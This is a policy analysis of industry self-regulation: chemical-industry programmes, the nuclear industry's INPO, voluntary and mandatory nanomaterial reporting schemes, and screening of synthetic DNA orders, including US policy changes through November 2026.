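If the lack of sanctions attracted poor performers to Responsible Care, a stricter programme should have attracted better ones. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash tested this in 2003 by comparing four trade association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox's summary in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003), more polluting firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Unlike the less successful programmes, those that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who broke the rules.

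The explanation is tentative because it rests on only four programmes, and Lenox presents it as speculation. The industries also differed in many other ways. The comparison is also about who joined, so it doesn't show that the threat of expulsion made members cleaner afterwards.

The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members buy chemicals from manufacturers and deliver them to customers, enforced its own programme by suspending and expelling members. It started the programme in 1991 and the following year suspended several companies that had missed the deadline for assessing themselves. All of them later met the requirements and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside checker. It then made on-site audits compulsory and expelled nine more companies for refusing one. By April 2000 the auditors had carried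 out more than 120 checks and told three companies to correct problems and pay for another audit.

The distributors were stricter than the manufacturers because their business partners expected it. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled their products, and distributors were tired of a separate inspection from every supplier. A common audit solved that problem. A distributor that failed to satisfy the manufacturers could lose its supply. Nash concludes that environmental codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on the firms they trade with. She also found that no studies had yet measured whether the distributors' stricter programme reduced pollution. The association also didn't publish the names of the companies it removed, so the public could not avoid them.

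### Compulsory certification

Responsible Care gradually added outside checks. From 1994, members could ask for a review by a team that included managers from other chemical companies and someone from the local community. By July 2000, about half had done so. The reviewers checked whether a company had a written plan for transport accidents, for example, but not whether the plan would work.

In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced a much larger reform. It told the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King's research with Lenox may have contributed to the change. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report crediting their work with a direct role in improving the programme.

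Independent certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that accredited auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and that the company must renew its certificate every three years. The company has to show that it sets goals, works towards them and reviews the results, but it doesn't have to bring its emissions below any particular level.

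In the final version of that study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare how emissions changed at member and non-member plants once certification became compulsory. They found that certification had no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), which used data from 1,136 plants, also found no such effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

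Outside checks may still be useful despite these results. Many members had already been through the optional review, so certification may have changed little for them, and serious accidents are so rare that a modest improvement would be hard to detect. Evidence on ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard that the new certificate followed, is also more encouraging. Vidovic and colleagues consider two studies of it the most systematic, and both found that certified plants cut their pollution more than others. But an audit of management systems can only give the public good grounds for believing that a company has such a system.

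By the time of the reform, government rules covered most of Responsible Care's activities. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that the share rose from 13% in 1988 to 75% in 2002. Voluntary practice may have prepared the way for regulation, or Congress and the agencies might have written the same rules without it. Either way, members were increasingly promising to do what the law already required, so certification had less to add.

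### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. The National Academies record that eight senior utility executives were coordinating the industry's response by April. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power* says the utilities incorporated the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, before the presidential commission on the accident released its final report.

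INPO's main activity is inspecting plants. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reported that around 2011 it was visiting 66 sites with 104 reactors every 24 months. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other nuclear plants, who watch people at work as well as reading documents. In slides for a talk at the think tank CSIS, INPO describes the reviews as "intrusive" and says the standard is excellence, rather than compliance with government rules.

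INPO then rates each plant from 1 (the best) to 5. All the chief executives attend the annual conference, where they see one another's ratings in a closed session. An executive whose plant has done badly has to face the people whose opinion probably matters most to him or her, and they have a strong interest in seeing the plant improve. Many of these executives also sit on INPO's board. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls this arrangement unique because the industry oversees INPO but has also given it ample authority to press individual members to change.

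Insurance gives INPO further power. US utilities insure their reactors largely through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that they own, so each has a stake in how safely the others operate. They also share the cost of injuries and damage to the public from an accident at any reactor if these exceed its owner's cover. Jack Devanney, a blogger who strongly prefers INPO to the government regulator, writes that it would be "nearly impossible" to insure a US plant that did not belong to it. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry insurance, so a utility that left INPO could end up unable to operate. On paper, this gives the insurer great power to keep utilities in INPO, but none has tested it by leaving.

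The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and can shut them down, gives INPO leverage over utilities. INPO normally keeps its findings from the public and tries to solve problems within the industry. But King and Lenox report that it has twice chosen to show the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then carried out its own inspections, and in one case ordered a shutdown. Other utilities know from these cases that the same could happen to them.

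### The evidence that INPO worked

The industry's performance improved greatly after 1979. In 1980, US reactors generated about 56% of the electricity they could have produced. By the early 2000s, they generated about 90%, partly because they had fewer unplanned shutdowns. In a detailed 1994 study, Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

Some of the evidence people cite for INPO is much weaker. In 2009 an industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee that radiation from US commercial nuclear plants had not injured any member of the public in more than 50 years. INPO had existed for only 30 of those years, and the record was equally clean before then, so it can't show that INPO made a difference. Reliabilityweb's chart of industry accidents starts in 1997, when INPO was already 18 years old, so it has no earlier period for comparison.

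There is also no comparison group, because every nuclear utility joined INPO at about the same time. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this as a reason for studying Responsible Care instead of programmes in more concentrated industries. Much else changed too. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency planning. Utilities learned from experience, and could earn more by keeping their reactors running. INPO's Jeff Place, in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), gives the utilities "the bulk of the credit" and describes INPO as one of several organisations that helped. INPO probably made plants safer, given how closely it inspects them and how much pressure it can apply, but nobody can say by how much.

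Critics object that INPO's reports are secret. People who live near a reactor can't find out how INPO rates it, and independent researchers can't check whether the ratings predict accidents. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to withhold INPO reports from the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group that had requested them. INPO's defenders reply that plant staff speak more openly about mistakes when they know their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. This is plausible, and such openness may well make inspections more useful. But the secrecy means that INPO can do a lot for compliance but much less for credibility, because the public has to trust an organisation that the utilities pay for.

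### Why INPO had more power over its members

In both industries, companies shared a reputation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that nuclear utilities recognised that each one's actions affected all the others, and chemical companies had learned the same from Bhopal. But a chemical company could free ride more easily than a nuclear utility, because it was one of about 1,500, while INPO had only 27 member utilities. King and Lenox add that a trade association can protect an industry's reputation by changing what people think of it, without reducing pollution. Changing public opinion would not have been enough for the nuclear utilities, because another reactor meltdown would have imposed costs on all of them and possibly ended their industry.

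Both programmes also relied on peer pressure among chief executives. Chemical executives compared reports that companies had written about themselves, while nuclear executives saw ratings from inspectors who had visited the plants. A chemical company under too much pressure could resign from the association and keep operating, but a nuclear utility that resigned risked losing its insurance.

Government enforcement also differed between the two industries. Chemical companies had to obey environmental laws, but for most of Responsible Care's early years no agency could punish them for ignoring the parts of the programme that went beyond those laws. Nuclear utilities had what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." They could also afford more safety, because government regulation limited the competition between them.

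All these differences favour the same programme, so comparing two industries can't show which difference mattered most. King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders," who know what is happening inside a company but don't belong to the industry. In 2010 the White House commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered recommending a version of INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported in *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

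## Nanotechnology: voluntary reporting schemes and codes of conduct

Responsible Care called for chemical companies to change how they ran their plants. When some of the same companies began to sell nanomaterials, the US and British governments asked them for information about what they were making and how safe it was. This looked like an easier request to meet, but few companies provided the information. The United States did not make reporting compulsory until 2017, and the rule has produced surprisingly few reports.

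The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses the term "nanoscale materials" for substances with structures of about 1 to 100 nanometres. A human hair is 80,000 to 100,000 nanometres wide, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet*. Materials can be stronger, lighter or more reactive at this scale, partly because small particles have more surface for their weight and chemical reactions take place at the surface. Manufacturers use nanoscale materials in electronics, paints, sports equipment and stain-resistant clothing. But the same properties might make a substance more harmful, so tests on ordinary silver, for example, may not show whether nanoscale silver is safe.

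Regulators lacked better data partly because of US chemicals law. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify EPA before it makes a chemical that is new to the market. EPA has long held that smaller particles of an existing chemical are still the same chemical, so a company could start selling nanoscale silver without telling the agency. Carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, count as new because their molecular structure differs from that of graphite. The voluntary programme was mainly meant to fill the gap for existing chemicals.

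### EPA's voluntary programme

EPA launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008, two and a half years after its first public meeting on the idea. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) describes two tiers. In the Basic Program, companies reported what they already knew about a material's properties, hazards, uses and possible human exposure, along with the precautions they took. In the In-Depth Program, companies would pay for new safety tests on representative materials, following a plan agreed with EPA. Several companies could share the work.

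To promote the programme, the agency contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations by letter, by phone or in meetings, and its staff gave talks at over 30 conferences and other events. The agency asked for the first reports within six months, and 16 companies and associations met that deadline. By 8 December 2008, 29 had submitted reports, covering 123 nanomaterials, and another seven had promised to report.

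Only four companies had joined the testing tier by then, and all offered carbon nanotubes or a similar carbon particle. BASF, Dow, DuPont and General Electric had sent reports to the Basic Program, but none volunteered for testing.

Most reports described the material, its uses and the company's precautions. Very few included studies of whether the material was toxic or what happened to it in the environment, which EPA needed to estimate risks. Companies also marked much of the information as confidential, so the public could not see it. EPA could not tell whether a company had reported all its nanomaterials.

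Segerson's model of why firms volunteer helps explain the poor response. Filling in a form costs little, but testing is expensive, and EPA offered no subsidy and was not preparing a compulsory rule. Customers were unlikely to notice who had taken part. A company that tested its material might also find a serious hazard, which US law would require it to report. Even the Basic Program carried some legal risk, because it helped EPA identify several companies that should have filed notices for their nanotubes or other new carbon materials.

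### How much of the market the programme covered

EPA had no complete list of companies that made nanomaterials, so it estimated the number of materials instead, using two public databases. Nanowerk, a nanotechnology website, listed materials that suppliers offered for sale. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, listed 606 consumer products whose makers appeared to claim that they contained nanomaterials.

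Nanowerk's list included many materials that suppliers probably made only to order or for research. EPA therefore counted a chemical as commercially relevant if Nanowerk listed at least five forms of it, or if the Wilson Center listed even one product that probably contained it. It left out new chemicals such as nanotubes. After adding the chemicals that companies had reported as commercial, EPA arrived at a total of 91 and compared it with the reports it had received by 1 September 2008:

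| | Chemicals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Commercially relevant | 91 | 100% |
| Appeared in a company's report | 28 | 31% |
| Appeared in a report of commercial production | 15 | 16% |

The last two rows differ by 13 chemicals, which appeared only in reports about research and development. For 76 of the 91 chemicals, then, no one had told EPA that they were producing a nanoscale form commercially.

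The result depends on the threshold of five forms, which EPA described as a starting point for discussion. With no threshold, the two databases and the companies' reports together contained 234 existing chemicals, of which companies had reported 34 (15%).

Coverage was even lower when counted by nanomaterial instead of by chemical. EPA estimated that about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale were missing from the programme. Titanium dioxide particles of 10 and 20 nanometres, for example, are one chemical but two nanomaterials, and may behave differently in the body. In a count by chemical, titanium dioxide is covered once one company reports one form, even if other companies sell dozens of unreported forms.

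Richard Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, a US campaign group, arrived at similar figures in *Nano Confessions*, a blog post analysing the interim report. He first wrote that companies had reported 123 of more than 1,600 commercial nanomaterials, then corrected the total to more than 1,800. The share is 7–8% either way.

All these totals are rough. The databases included cosmetics and pesticides, which other laws cover, and products from foreign companies that may never have sold them in the United States. They also missed products whose makers did not advertise their nanomaterials. But the 123 reported materials would make up at least half the market only if the true total were below 250, and EPA's estimate seems unlikely to be that wrong.

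### Success or failure?

EPA nevertheless wrote that the programme "can be considered successful." In less than a year, it had obtained a lot of information that it would not otherwise have had, including details of the precautions companies were taking. The reports also covered 12 of the 14 nanomaterials that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had chosen for an international testing project. That suggested the OECD had picked materials that companies used.

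These benefits were real, but the standard is low, because almost any response would have left EPA better informed. In 2005 an advisory committee had suggested some stricter criteria, including the participation rate and the amount and quality of the information. EPA acknowledged that it still needed progress on both. It also concluded from the testing tier that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials."

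The Environmental Defense Fund thought the programme had failed. In its 2009 piece *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety*, Denison said that the agency had "squandered precious time." Denison had served on the 2005 advisory committee, which included a range of interest groups. By Denison's account, EPA had been advised to limit the basic part of the programme to six months and to start drafting compulsory reporting rules at the same time, as a backstop. EPA instead left the programme open for two years and did not begin work on a rule.

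Denison had an interest in showing that the committee had been right, but the interim report largely supports the criticism. It is less certain that a backstop would have changed the outcome. The prospect of a rule should have made companies more willing to volunteer, but they also consider how soon a rule is likely to arrive. EPA took about eight years to finish one after deciding to write it, and a threat that distant might not have worried many companies in 2008.

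### The British scheme

Britain had already tried a similar scheme, with even less success. In March 2006 the environment department, Defra, proposed a Voluntary Reporting Scheme for companies that made, imported or used nanomaterials, and received 37 replies to its consultation. Many respondents pointed out that the scheme would work only if industry took part fully, and some wanted it to be compulsory from the start. Companies worried that competitors would see their data.

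Defra (2006) replied that it did not yet have enough evidence to justify a compulsory scheme. The voluntary scheme was meant to collect that evidence, so if companies had little to report, or chose not to report it, ministers would still lack the grounds to compel them. Defra did promise to act as quickly as possible if it became clear during the scheme's two years that more controls were needed.

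The department also made reporting easy. It set no minimum production volume, invited universities to take part, accepted forms that companies had prepared for other governments, and promised to keep data confidential unless the owner agreed to release it. The form was long, but companies could fill in as much of it as they liked.

The scheme opened in September 2006. *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008) reported that the scheme had received nine submissions by May 2008, seven from industry and two from academia, none of them in the latest quarter. Defra then paid for a telephone survey of companies and researchers and offered to visit anyone who wanted help with the form. By December 2008 the total had reached 11.

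EPA wrote that it had learned from other countries' schemes that confidentiality, outreach and deadlines were important. That may be why its programme attracted more participants in one year than Britain's did in two, although the United States also had far more companies. Australia was making a voluntary request for information in 2008, while Canada was preparing a compulsory survey.

### The US reporting rule of 2017

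In the interim report, EPA said it would consider compulsory rules for reporting and testing. It proposed a reporting rule in April 2015 and published the final version, EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017), on 12 January 2017. The agency then postponed the rule's effective date from May to August of that year. Companies had a year from then to report on materials they were already making, so the first deadline fell in August 2018, more than ten years after the voluntary programme began. The Environmental Defense Fund blamed the slow progress on opposition from industry and other parts of the federal government.

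The rule was issued under the general chemicals law, so it is consistent with Marchant's observation that the United States has no law specific to nanotechnology. A company must report each material once, giving its chemical identity, production volume, methods of manufacture and use, potential human exposure, and any health and safety data. It must report a new material before production starts.

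Like the Basic Program, the rule doesn't require companies to test anything. They only have to report what they know or can reasonably find out, so if nobody has studied a material's toxicity, a company can comply fully without telling EPA whether the material is toxic. EPA decided not to publish an inventory of nanomaterials based on the reports, although it makes the non-confidential information available online.

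The definition of a reportable material is narrow. The particles must have a property that depends on their size, and that property must be one of the reasons for making the material that way. A company that makes several versions of the same chemical may have to report each one separately, but often only if it changed its process in order to alter the material's size or properties. The average particle size must also have shifted by more than seven times the standard deviation of the measurements, and one of four other properties, such as surface area, must have shifted by a similar margin. In EPA's example, a new version of a material with a surface area of 50 square metres per gram and a standard deviation of 5 would need to reach about 85. The aim was to avoid a new report for every slightly different batch, but a company can make quite large changes without having to report them.

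Some small companies are exempt from reporting, as are companies that make small quantities solely for research. Companies also did not have to repeat what they had told EPA under the voluntary programme or in a new-chemical notice filed since 2005.

### What the rule produced

EPA expected many more reports than it got. It estimated that the rule would cost industry about $28 million in the first year and $3 million a year after that. US agencies must renew their paperwork estimates every few years, and EPA lowered its estimates for this rule. EPA's *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)* (2020) reduced the expected number of responses from 1,043 a year to 285, mainly because companies had finished reporting the materials they already made. EPA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2024) cut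 the estimate to 16 companies in total, after the agency counted the reports it had received over the previous three years.

The rule was still in force in 2025, when EPA again renewed the rule's paperwork approval. By then the agency expected about five companies to send a total of nine reports a year. The US entry in OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026) counts 90 notifications up to May 2025, only one of them from the previous 12 months.

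The voluntary programme collected information on 123 materials in less than a year, but this figure is not comparable with the 90 notifications under the compulsory rule. Many of the 123 were research materials, which the rule mostly exempts, and companies did not have to report materials again if they had already reported them voluntarily. The 90 notifications are therefore largely additional to the 123. Together they come to only 213, while EPA had estimated in 2009 that well over 1,000 nanomaterials were probably on sale.

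The exemptions and the narrow definition may explain most of the gap. Some companies may also be ignoring the rule or unaware of it. EPA still has no complete list of nanomaterials to check the reports against, so it has the same difficulty judging compliance with the rule as it had judging participation in the voluntary programme. EPA wrote in its 2025 renewal, *Consolidation of Certain Reporting and Recordkeeping Under Section 8*, that thousands of products on the market used nanoscale materials and that data on these substances were widely recognised to be limited. It had said much the same about the data in 2009.

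A different compulsory system has worked better. Companies that want to make a new chemical, such as a carbon nanotube, must wait for EPA to review it. The agency received more than 50 notices for new nanomaterials between 2005 and the end of 2008, and the total had reached almost 300 by 2025, according to the OECD document. The obvious difference is that companies must file a notice to get legal permission to sell their products, whereas they get nothing comparable for complying with the reporting rule.

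The review also lets EPA act when it knows very little. EPA usually lacks good safety data on new nanomaterials, so it allows production only on certain conditions. For example, workers must wear protective equipment, and the company may not release the material into rivers or directly into the air. These conditions reduce the harm if the material turns out to be dangerous, though they don't show how dangerous it is. Some nanomaterials have turned out to be dangerous, including certain multi-walled carbon nanotubes, which the European Union classified as presumed human carcinogens in October 2024.

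### Compulsory reporting in Europe

France made reporting compulsory before the United States did. From 2013, any organisation that made, imported or distributed at least 100 grams of a nanoscale substance in a year had to declare it to a national register, R-Nano. In the first year, more than 900 organisations declared about 500,000 tonnes of material.

Compulsion was not the only reason France received far more submissions than Britain's 11. France required annual declarations from distributors as well as manufacturers, and its definition included substances such as carbon black, a pigment and rubber additive that industry had used in huge quantities for decades. The register solved much of the participation problem but was less successful at producing useful safety data. The French health and safety agency ANSES, which runs the register, found in a 2020 review that much of the information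 on the materials was missing or of poor quality.

The European Union's experience is similar. Its main chemicals law, REACH, requires companies to register the chemicals they make or import, and since 2020 it has required specific information on nanoscale forms. The German authorities reviewed these rules after five years and concluded that they still had too little data on which nanomaterials were on the market and how companies used them. The OECD document lists their reasons. Some of the necessary test methods did not exist or did not yet suit nanomaterials. Companies often did not update old registrations because nothing required them to, and the European Chemicals Agency had checked only a few. A company that bought an ordinary chemical and ground it down to the nanoscale did not have to register the result.

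Mandatory reporting brought in far more companies than voluntary schemes did, at least in France, but it did not reliably produce better data. Requiring a company to submit a toxicity study doesn't make the study informative if scientists haven't agreed on how to do it. Some of the voluntary schemes' poor results were probably also due to this lack of agreed methods, rather than to companies' unwillingness to cooperate.

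### The European code of conduct for research

In February 2008, less than two weeks after EPA launched its programme, the European Commission recommended a code of conduct for nanotechnology research. The code set out seven principles for governments, funders, universities, companies and individual researchers. Under these principles, research should, for example, be comprehensible to the public, safe, sustainable and open to the views of everyone with an interest in it.

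Some of the more detailed guidelines were demanding. Under one, researchers should avoid putting nanoscale objects into food, toys or cosmetics until long-term safety studies were available. The principle of accountability made researchers responsible for the effects of their work on future generations, a heavy responsibility for someone doing basic research. But the code was voluntary and set no penalties. The Commission asked member states to follow it and encourage others to do so.

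Participation in a code like this is hard to measure. The code had no membership list, and an organisation could say it had adopted the code after only mentioning it on a website. Agreement with the principles would be a weak sign of support, because a researcher can agree that research should be safe and sustainable without changing anything in the laboratory.

Surveys can easily overstate how well known such a code is, because people interested in ethics and regulation are more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. A chemist who has never heard of the code and does not care about it will probably ignore the invitation.

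The code also lacked the advantages of the recombinant DNA guidelines, which scientists had requested and NIH had tied to its grants. The Commission issued the nanotechnology code, which covered work from medicine to materials science and depended on 27 governments to promote it. The code also gave researchers few specific instructions. For example, it did not specify what accountability to future generations required, whereas biologists could look up the right type of laboratory for an experiment in the DNA guidelines.

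### The DuPont framework

The Environmental Defense Fund supported some voluntary measures. In June 2007 it and DuPont published the Nano Risk Framework, a procedure that any company could use to assess a nanomaterial. The company describes the material and its intended use, then works out how people or the environment might be exposed to it at each stage from manufacture to disposal. It evaluates the risks, chooses precautions, decides whether to go ahead, and records its reasons. It reviews the decision as new information arrives. Where data are missing, it is supposed to assume the reasonable worst case.

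This last feature gives a company a reason to run tests, because a good result lets it drop expensive precautions. EPA's programme had no such incentive. DuPont tried the procedure on three materials, including carbon nanotubes and a form of titanium dioxide, and said it would use the procedure for its own nanomaterials.

A coalition of trade unions and environmental groups rejected the framework before it was finished, objecting that a voluntary procedure written partly by a large manufacturer could delay the binding rules they wanted. The Environmental Defense Fund was also asking for binding rules, and its criticism of EPA 18 months later shows that working with DuPont had not changed its position.

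Little is known about how many other companies adopted the framework. It was free to download, and companies that used it did not have to register, publish their assessments or let anyone check them. Some may have followed every step without telling anyone, and a company's praise for the framework did not show that it had used it. DuPont reported to EPA's Basic Program in 2008 but did not join the testing tier.

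## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The nanotechnology schemes mostly asked companies for information. Companies that make synthetic DNA have promised to turn away orders that look dangerous, which is more costly. Several were already doing this in the 2000s, when no law required it. Many of the leading companies now want governments to make screening compulsory, because competitors can save money by not screening. The United States partly did so in November 2026 with a policy that covers federally funded buyers.

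### What the companies sell and what they check

A customer sends a DNA synthesis company a sequence of letters, each standing for one chemical unit, or nucleotide. The company builds the molecule and ships it. Short pieces are called oligonucleotides. Longer pieces can contain a whole gene, and researchers can join them into the complete genome of a virus or bacterium. Some laboratories instead make DNA on site with their own machine, called a benchtop synthesizer.

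Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines and gene therapies, among other things. But in 2002 scientists in New York State showed they could make infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA without starting from a live virus. Governments had relied partly on controlling access to samples of dangerous pathogens, and this was a way around those controls.

Screening covers both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. An expert reviews any match, because many scientists study pathogens for good reasons and harmless organisms share some of the same genes. The company also checks who the customer is and, if the sequence is worrying, whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. It can then fill the order, ask more questions or refuse, and it can report the customer to the authorities.

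*Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), by the NSCEB, a commission set up by the US Congress, pointed out that the law did not require a company to do anything when it received a worrying order. Supplying certain regulated sequences to an unauthorised buyer was already illegal, but companies had no general duty to check orders for them.

### The consortium and the first US guidance

In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to buy a short piece of smallpox DNA, which was delivered to a house in London. That summer seven companies formed an association to agree on common safety practices. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey write in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026) that the founders also wanted to lobby for sensible regulation before anything bad happened. The association depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

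Two rival standards appeared in 2009. A group led by German firms drafted a code under which human experts would review suspicious orders. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster and cheaper automatic check against a preselected, continually updated list. Critics said this would catch less than many firms' existing methods, and the two companies soon dropped the idea. That November, they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol included expert review. Members also agreed to screen every gene order, check their customers and keep records for eight years.

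The US Department of Health and Human Services published its own screening guidance in October 2010. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, no national government had issued such guidance before. The US guidance was voluntary, even for scientists with federal grants, and covered only double-stranded DNA, the form in which companies usually sell genes.

Officials took 13 years to update the guidance, although they had chosen it over legislation partly because they could update it easily as the science changed. A White House review begun in 2018 lapsed, and the health department began again in 2020. The new version, released in October 2023, added RNA and single-stranded DNA, shorter sequences, and harmful sequences from organisms that the government did not regulate. It also gave advice to resellers, research institutions and makers of benchtop machines.

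### How much of the market takes part

The usual estimate is that the consortium's members account for about 80% of the market. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a paper from a US association of engineering biologists, attributes the figure to the consortium and describes it as a share of the world's capacity to make DNA. Capacity may differ from sales, and the consortium has an interest in reporting a high number. EBRC calls the percentage of commercial DNA that companies screen "unknown."

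The true share could be higher than 80%, because some companies outside the consortium also screen their orders, and a 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, found widespread voluntary compliance with the US guidance. It could also be lower, because some members may screen badly.

A share of capacity is also a poor guide to how many companies take part. IFP, a Washington think tank, counts roughly 200 gene synthesis companies worldwide in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Suppose 40 of them belonged to the consortium and had 80% of the capacity. The other 160 would be small, but someone with bad intentions needs only one willing seller. IFP therefore sets its target as a share of companies, and wants more than 80% of them to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It says voluntary efforts have not achieved the coverage needed.

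IFP also modelled how much protection partial screening provides. Raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% made almost no difference, but the benefits grew quickly above 50–60%. This result depends on buyers not knowing which companies screen. If they do, even high coverage may achieve little.

### Why screening puts careful firms at a disadvantage

Screening software is no longer expensive, and some of it is free. Checking customers costs more because someone has to look up their employers, publications and any sanctions against them. IFP cites a study that put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. At those rates, a company with 10,000 new customers a year would spend about $140,000 with a human reviewer or $12,000 with help from AI.

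Even the smaller sum brings the company little benefit. Screening mainly lowers the risk of a deliberate epidemic, and nearly all of that benefit goes to other people. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so companies see the danger as remote. Investigators would also find it difficult to trace misused DNA back to the seller, so the seller has little liability to fear.

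The price of DNA has fallen, so the cost of expert review takes up a larger share of each sale. A company that skips the checks can charge less or deliver sooner, and so take customers from the firms that screen. This makes free riding a worse problem here than in Dawson and Segerson's pollution example, where the firm that stayed out only avoided a cost.

Customers can reverse this incentive by insisting on screening. IFP spoke to a German company that had started using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) estimates that the United States buys roughly 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. US grant rules can therefore influence companies in other countries.

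### The 2024 framework and the order to replace it

A US advisory board had recommended using federal grants in this way in 2006, much as NIH had done with recombinant DNA. President Biden required it in an October 2023 executive order on AI. The resulting framework, which the White House issued in April 2024 and revised that September, required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from companies that followed its screening rules. The requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025.

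To qualify, a company only had to declare that it complied, either on its website or when a customer asked. *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a web page from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, offered companies a sample declaration form. The centre also listed the companies that had made the declaration, so that researchers could find an eligible seller. Biden's order had told two agencies to develop technical standards and stress tests, but neither had finished when President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025.

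On 5 May 2025, nine days after the purchasing rule was due to start, Trump signed a new order directing officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and to plan by November how to extend screening beyond federally funded research. Both deadlines passed, and there was still no replacement when Epstein and colleagues published their history in June 2026. Some researchers were unsure whether even the voluntary guidance of 2023 still applied. The advocacy group ARI had warned about this kind of reversal in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), which urged Congress to put the requirement into law. Companies have less reason to invest in screening if the next president may drop the rule.

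### Self-attestation and independent tests

Epstein and colleagues describe a test, reported in May 2024, in which 36 of 38 providers shipped material that the testers thought screening should have caught. Twelve of the 38 belonged to the consortium, so at least ten of its members shipped such material.

The consortium called the study misleading. It said the companies knew that the orders came from people connected with prominent university laboratories, and that its members had screened both the orders and the customers correctly. The objection is reasonable because a company that recognises a legitimate customer may be right to fill an unusual order. The test therefore doesn't show that 95% of companies would supply a terrorist. But IFP, which acknowledges the dispute, says several unpublished studies done with industry and government also found screening inadequate. Those studies add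 only limited support because outsiders can't examine them.

Companies' own declarations could not have settled which side is right. A company can truthfully declare that it screens every order while using software that misses dangerous sequences or staff who approve customers too readily. Only a test can show how well the screening works, and the company itself may not know. Researchers who interviewed 18 companies found that they differed in how sensitive their screening was and how they monitored it. The researchers blamed a lack of standardised oversight.

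A test also needs an agreed definition of failure. A working group of the consortium found that governments had not made clear which sequences companies should flag, or in what circumstances. Two companies could therefore treat the same order differently and both believe they had complied. Without a common standard, a poor test result may partly reflect disagreement about what counts as dangerous.

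Tests can also lead to improvements. In October 2025 a team that included Microsoft and two DNA manufacturers reported that AI tools for designing proteins could help dangerous sequences get past some screening software. Companies using that software could have declared their compliance in good faith. The team helped develop a patch, and in a second test the updated software missed only 3% of the dangerous sequences.

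EBRC has planned a more systematic exercise, described in its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*. A team will invent sequences and customer profiles and submit them through companies' normal ordering systems. EBRC is consulting the companies on the design, which may make it harder for them to dismiss the results.

### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It will take full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the non-profit security organisation NTI. The main change is that the government will no longer take companies' word that they comply. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences and verify the screening services. It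 will also test the services and the sellers by trying to get past their checks.

| | Binding on | Who vouches for the screening |
|---|---|---|
| **2010 and 2023 guidance** | Nobody | The seller |
| **2024 framework** | Federally funded buyers, from April 2025 | The seller |
| **2026 policy** | Federally funded buyers, fully from October 2027 | NIST |

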